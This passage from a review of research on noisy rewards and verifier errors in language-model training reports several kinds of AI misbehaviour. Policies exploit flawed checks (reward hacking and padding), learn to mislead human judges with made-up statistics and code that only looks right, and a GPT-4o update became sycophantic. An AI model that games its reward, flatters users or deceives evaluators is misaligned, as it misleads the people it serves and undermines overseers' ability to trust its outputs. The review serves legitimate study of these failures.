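Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. Each time a prompt came up, they chose at random, with a set probability, whether to invert every test result for all 16 of the policy's programs.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, changed the reference answers and left the check alone. For math problems, they used wrong answers that the model itself had produced, taken from an earlier dataset that had seemed to show that models learn well even from wrong answers. They found that 16.4 percent of the dataset's "wrong" answers were right, and removed them. They also had people check 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries. The reference query was wrong in 372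 of them, so they compared training on the original and corrected versions.

| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Zhu and Kang, database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Mainly Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five models, 32 to 685 billion parameters |
| Error | All test results for a prompt inverted | Reference answer replaced by the model's own mistake | Annotators' mistakes in the reference |
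| Same error every time? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss compared with clean training | 0.6 points at 10% noise, 2.0 at 30% | 1.5 points at 10% noise, 9.8 at 100% | 5.7 to 12.1 points at 62% noise |

Both losses at 10 percent noise are small, and the one Plesner and colleagues found is uncertain. They tested on only 90 problems, and even at 20 percent noise their confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They measure the average share of unit tests passed, minus a penalty for missing code, while Zhu and Kang report the share of problems solved.

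The same noise rate also affects rewards differently in the two designs. A flip reverses every reward for a prompt. A wrong reference answer makes the check reject every correct response but accept only the wrong responses that match it. Suppose a policy solves a problem 50 percent of the time, gives one common wrong answer 20 percent of the time, and gives other wrong answers 30 percent of the time. If the reference is the common wrong answer, FN is 100 percent and FP is 40 percent, so J for that problem is −0.4.

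If half of the problems have such a reference and the rest have correct ones, the pooled rates are 50 and 20 percent, which gives a seemingly safe J of 0.3. But the policy still learns the popular mistake on the affected problems, so the condition has to hold for each prompt and not only on average. In the math experiment, the policy earned 149 percent more reward from the wrong answers than from the clean ones, because the wrong answers were mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

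However, fixed errors aren't worse at every noise rate. At 50 percent noise, training still rewarded the right answer on half of Zhu and Kang's problems, and the policy lost a little over 3 points on the math test MATH-500. In the Python experiment, flipping half the groups removed nearly all information about correctness, and the average score fell by 53 points.

The difference between redrawn and fixed errors explains much of the disagreement, but the papers also differ in task, policy and measure, and neither team tested both kinds of error on the same problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a closer comparison, in which flipping the rewards for 40 percent of math questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. That loss is about as large as the one Zhu and Kang found with 50 percent wrong answers, so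 the two titles disagree partly because the teams differ on how large a loss matters.

Inverting whole groups is also a mild form of noise. If all 16 programs are right, the inversion leaves them tied, and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the check misjudges only one of them, that program gets a lower reward than the rest, and the policy learns to avoid it. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the results of 10 percent of programs individually, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 when they inverted whole groups and 0.884 without noise. Flipping individual test results lowered the score to 0.852. They ran each of these two finer kinds of noise only twice.

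The same team also replaced the unit tests with language models acting as judges, which predicted whether each test would pass. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.871. The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. This looks like overoptimization, although there was only one run with each judge. Both judges recognized more than 90 percent of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect results.

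### Errors that a policy can find

A model can't exploit random flips, because nothing in a response makes them more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the response, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums of decimal numbers, where the exact answer is always available, and built specific flaws into the check.

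Random errors and systematic false negatives usually delayed learning, but the policy eventually reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect check. For example, when the check rejected right answers in a common format, the policy switched to another format. Systematic false positives caused either a plateau, where accuracy stopped rising too early, or a collapse. In one experiment, the check accepted any response containing a certain word. Depending on the word, OLMo's final accuracy was 64.3 or 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent after clean training.

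The J formula helps explain the plateau. As the policy learns to trigger the flaw, the false-positive rate rises toward 100 percent and J falls toward zero. Nearly every response then earns the same reward, so the policy has almost nothing left to learn from.

To explain the collapse, Egashira and colleagues examined how the policies' answers changed along with each word. The policies adopted a whole style of answer in which the word was common, rather than just inserting it. Rewarding that style does limited harm if it goes with correct work. The team measured this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the perfect check, of the responses that contain the feature. When the conditional advantage is negative and the feature is common at the start, the policy collapses because training rewards a style that makes answers worse. If the feature is rare, it tends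 to disappear before the policy can exploit it.

The error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In another experiment, the check accepted answers close to the right one on either side. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept close answers on only one side, it had fewer false positives before training, but the policy did worse, probably because it learned to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

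When the perfect check was used for one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct work.

Persistent false positives are harmless if the policy doesn't learn to produce them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared ordinary unit tests, which always accept certain wrong programs, with stricter ones. After 400 steps, the policy trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong programs that passed did not become more common during training.

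The main conclusion of Gupta and Joshi's review is that the harm from a noisy check depends less on how often it errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. They report that random errors mostly slow learning and that errors the policy can't exploit cause gradual or limited losses, while exploitable errors lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes from a low initial rate. In one set of studies they review, researchers gave a judge eight biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two.

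The evidence covers few kinds of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Some Qwen models improve on older math tests even when the rewards are random, possibly because the problems were in their earlier training data. Zhu and Kang reduced this risk by also testing on math competitions held after their model's release.

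In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derived conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. They also showed that the responses and rewards recorded during training are generally not enough to identify which accepted responses are wrong. They proposed auditing some of the responses for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

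### Correcting the reward

If developers know the two error rates, they can correct rewards the way CleanRM corrects labels, so that the errors cancel on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use the formula

corrected reward = (recorded reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With a false positive rate of 20 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29.

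In ordinary GRPO, this correction has no effect on the advantages. If the check accepts half of a large group, the recorded rewards of 1 and 0 become advantages of +1 and −1. The corrected rewards of 1.14 and −0.29 have an average of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so they produce the same advantages.

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. If the check accepts half of the group, about 43 percent of the responses are correct, so the true standard deviation is about 0.49. The advantages become +1.44 and −1.44. The team also tested a variant of GRPO that skips this division, where the correction multiplies each advantage by 1/J.

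The correction makes updates larger but never changes which responses in a group they favor. In the variant without the division, it has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. That may explain why one small Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards (71.0 percent) than with clean ones (65.7 percent), though El Mansouri and colleagues think the correction may have acted as a regularizer.

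When the rewards came from existing reward models, the team estimated the error rates on a fifth of the training problems, half of which had deliberately altered answers. The variant of the correction without the division raised accuracy on grade-school math by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On coding problems, where the reward model accepted 53 percent of the wrong programs, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points. Gupta and Joshi point out that these experiments left out clipping, a standard limit on how far each update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points, so some of the damage may have come from the training setup.

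*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar correction for a model that judges from images whether an agent has finished its task. All these methods assume that errors depend only on whether the response is right. Even when Zhu and Kang gave an earlier correction the exact share of wrong reference answers, it didn't reliably help. These corrections also can't remove a false positive that the policy has learned to trigger, because they still give that response a high reward.

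### A judge of writing and a deterministic check

In the job application example, suppose that an edit is good if it keeps all of the applicant's qualifications, and that half of the policy's edits are good. A program that looks for each qualification in its original wording rejects every bad edit, but it also rejects the 40 percent of good edits that paraphrase. A learned judge accepts every good edit, but it also accepts the 40 percent of bad edits that sound confident. Both are wrong on 20 percent of edits and have a J of 0.6.

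Training with the program teaches the policy to keep the original wording, so the program's false negatives disappear and its J rises toward 1. The resulting edits may be stiff, but they keep the qualifications. Training with the judge teaches the policy to sound confident, so the judge's false-positive rate rises toward 100 percent and its J falls to zero.

A deterministic check always scores the same response the same way, so its errors are persistent, and some may be easy to exploit. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) weakened an exact check in seven ways. Under one lenient version, the policy learned to pad its responses. Its reward reached 0.940 while its score on the exact check fell from 0.731 to 0.667, although with 96 test episodes the drop could be due to chance.

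Still, model-based judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500 a rule-based check rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. One reward model for math erred the other way, rejecting 39 percent of right answers and accepting only 2 percent of wrong ones. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes trained reward models as the most exploitable of the common reward sources, and lists wordiness and flattery as ways to mislead a language model judge.

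Exploitable errors should also be a problem in writing tasks, since a policy can easily make its text longer, more confident or more flattering. The tolerance for random flips in rewards does not carry over directly to preference labels, because a reward model can turn flipped labels into persistent errors. A policy that learns well despite 25 percent noise in its rewards may not learn well from a reward model trained on labels with 25 percent flipped.

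Writing also has no exact check to compare the judge with, and the criteria may be incomplete. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a strong judge applied written medical criteria without becoming less accurate during training. But when other judges compared responses without those criteria, they preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4 percent of prompts. A more accurate judge would not have fixed this, because the problem was in the criteria.

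Finally, pass-or-fail rewards have a maximum, unlike most reward model scores. Once a check accepts every response to a prompt, the advantages are all zero and that prompt no longer changes the policy. With a reward model, a policy that has learned to sound confident can score still higher by sounding more confident. Training on a flawed reward model could therefore keep changing the policy until the writing gets worse, whereas training on a check with the same flaw would plateau.

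## Evidence from human judges and deployed models

Overoptimization also occurs outside simulations, when people judge the results. In one project, people's ratings of summaries fell after heavy optimization, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's model because it flattered users. We can't tell from these cases how much of the harm came from label noise, annotators' biases or excessive optimization, because no team trained a second policy on cleaner labels.

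### Summaries that got worse

In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, using a different KL penalty for each. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

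Labelers preferred summaries from the project's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples.

Label noise may have made the decline start earlier, but the same project shows that a proxy can fail without it. ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how much wording it shares with a human-written one, uses no preference labels and so contains no label noise. When the team used ROUGE or a reward model to select the best of up to 2,048 summaries, quality as judged by people peaked sooner and much lower with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. ROUGE matched about 57 percent of labelers' choices between summaries from models trained on example summaries, but only about 50 percent, no better than guessing, between summaries from a policy trained on human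 feedback.

The reward model also had errors that random flips don't explain. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared the edited versions with the originals. When an edit made the summary longer, both people and the largest reward model tested preferred the edited version about 89 percent of the time. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76 percent of the time and the reward model only 66 percent. Random flips would have weakened the model's preference for both kinds of edit, so the difference suggests that the model favored length more than the labelers did.

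### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for overoptimization without collecting new human judgments. They split Anthropic's comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against the first model and scored the responses with the second. The two scores agreed early in training, but in every run the second model's score later fell behind the first's. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization than smaller ones.

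The second model can reveal only the errors that it doesn't share with the first. In the Gaussian model from the theory section, suppose the gold reward accounts for 50 percent of the variance in each model's scores, errors common to both models for 20 percent, and errors specific to its half of the data for 30 percent. If optimization raises the first model's score by 10 points, the second model's score rises by 7 and the gold reward by only 5. The test would then show a shortfall of 3 points when the true shortfall is 5.

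Random label errors contribute to the error peculiar to each model, because each half of the data contains different mistakes. So do accidental patterns that would arise in a small dataset even if every label were correct. The crowdworkers' shared liking for replies with web links, including broken ones, contributes to the error common to both models, which this test can't detect. The divergence therefore shows that policies exploited accidents of the data, and it probably understates total overoptimization. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same ways.

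Crowdworkers also compared versions of the policy saved at different points in training. They found large improvements, but their size did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the policy's responses having moved away from those in the reward model's training data.

Their remedy was iterated training, in which they trained a new policy roughly once a week for about five weeks. To test it, they trained two policies using about 44,000 comparisons each. One set contained only responses from the project's first model. The other drew a third of its comparisons from that model, a third from best-of-n sampling and a third from recent policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Better coverage is the likely reason, but Bai and colleagues also think the crowdworkers probably improved during the project,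 so cleaner labels may have contributed.

An earlier stage of the project produced a more visible failure. To collect data on harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the *more* harmful of two replies. The reward model could learn from these labels what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a good answer to a difficult request. Many of the resulting policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Perfectly consistent crowdworkers following the same instructions would have left the same gap in the data.

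### When training makes people worse judges

A policy might also learn to exploit the mistakes of the people who evaluate it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known answers. (This is a different Wen from the one who studied how reward model accuracy relates to policy gains.)

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and a more general one on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and 10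 programming students, who had 10 minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong: before | After | Wrong outputs that people approved: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
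| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised people's approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. Readers reported being persuaded by made-up statistics and quotations. The wrong programs produced after training were harder to read than those produced before it, and many passed every test the students wrote.

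The rate of these mistakes rose with training, and in one case people did worse than chance. Random label flips are different because a policy can't make them more likely.

Majority votes wouldn't fix this either, because voting makes an error less common only if each judge makes it less than half the time. Above that rate, voting makes the error more common. Suppose three people judge each answer independently and all wrong answers are equally convincing. At the rates in the first row, the majority would approve a wrong answer 37 percent of the time before training, slightly less often than a single judge, and 72 percent of the time after training, compared with 65 percent for a single judge.

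The programming result also shows why a reward's agreement with people is a weak safeguard. The two-test reward correlated with the students' judgments at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another. Actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. A reward can therefore predict human approval almost as well as another person and still favor programs that only look right. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness instead, more outputs were correct and approval of wrong ones rose much less.

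### A dispute about the reading task

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that much of the effect could come from faults in the training setup. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question, so the policy could seldom work out the right answer. The reward models never received the passage, so the reward could favor an argument only for how it sounded.

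Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer policy, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was about chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose during training. Missing information therefore explains why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but the decline in the original setup seems to have also depended on the older model or its prompts.

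They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. In a reply printed there, Wen's team says it left the missing passages out deliberately, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text.

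The critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such outputs, but the human error rates still validly measure how people responded to them. A reward model that can't check an argument against its source will reward persuasive writing. Giving annotators and reward models the source might prevent this.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case in a deployed product, an update to GPT-4o, which was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger or encouraging impulsive decisions.

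The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weight of a reward signal can reverse a policy's behavior. Suppose a user asks whether a paragraph in their job application is ready to send. An honest reply says it buries the main qualification, and a flattering reply says it's perfect. The primary reward scores the honest reply 0.5 points higher, and a reward learned from user ratings scores the flattering one 1 point higher. If the ratings reward is added to the primary reward with a weight of 0.4, the honest reply's total is 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and two replies equally likely at first, the ideal policy gives the honest reply 2.7 times as often as the flattering one. If the weight rises to 0.7,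 the flattering reply's total is 0.2 higher, and the policy gives it 7.4 times as often as the honest one.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it probably had the same bias as the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

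OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models earlier, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with honesty or personality even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

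This case is an example of optimizing a model on a biased signal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of label noise. The role of the ratings is also uncertain, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### A trial that varied the weight

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a more controlled test on a live chat product. A reward model learned to predict whether users would leave a heart, called a Love Reaction, on a message. The team trained three policies, with zero, moderate or heavy weight on this prediction, and randomly assigned users to them. Each policy answered at least a million prompts.

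Users left more hearts when the prediction had more weight. But when the team read the responses, they found that the policy with the heaviest weight had begun to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often leave a heart on a warm goodbye.

In this trial, a graph of hearts against optimization pressure would show no decline, because hearts kept increasing as the flaw appeared. The labelers in the summarization project could tell that the summaries were getting worse, and their votes showed it, but hearts measure what the reward model had learned to predict. User ratings can therefore miss overoptimization when the training labels came from the same kind of rating.

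### How developers check learned rewards now

Developers now check rewards for specific errors as well as overall accuracy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that its GPT-5 models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. The cause was a reward signal used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the signal scored answers with creature words higher than otherwise similar answers without them. Comparing near-identical answers can reveal a persistent error that average accuracy would hide.

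The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses. The habit also spread to other personalities. OpenAI explained that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as examples or preference data. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

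Correcting one bias can introduce its opposite. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A test that measured only sycophancy would not have detected this increase.

Many developers also use rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model applies to each response. Rubrics make a reward easier to inspect, but *CARE* (2026) notes that a policy can overoptimize them too, either by exploiting a badly written criterion or by misbehaving in a way no criterion covers. It addresses this by updating the rubrics during training, much as Bai and colleagues collected fresh comparisons. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes how the research system DR Tulu does this by adding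 negative rules whenever the policy finds a new loophole.

Models that apply rubrics also make mistakes. To train such a model, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores each response with several stronger models and keeps the median score for each criterion. The median removes an error made by one model but not an error that most of them share.

Rubrics can themselves depend on human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports. The model earns reward when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected, and two further signals measure the rubric's format and quality. A reversed preference label would reward a rubric for ranking the worse report first, so label noise can affect what the final policy learns.
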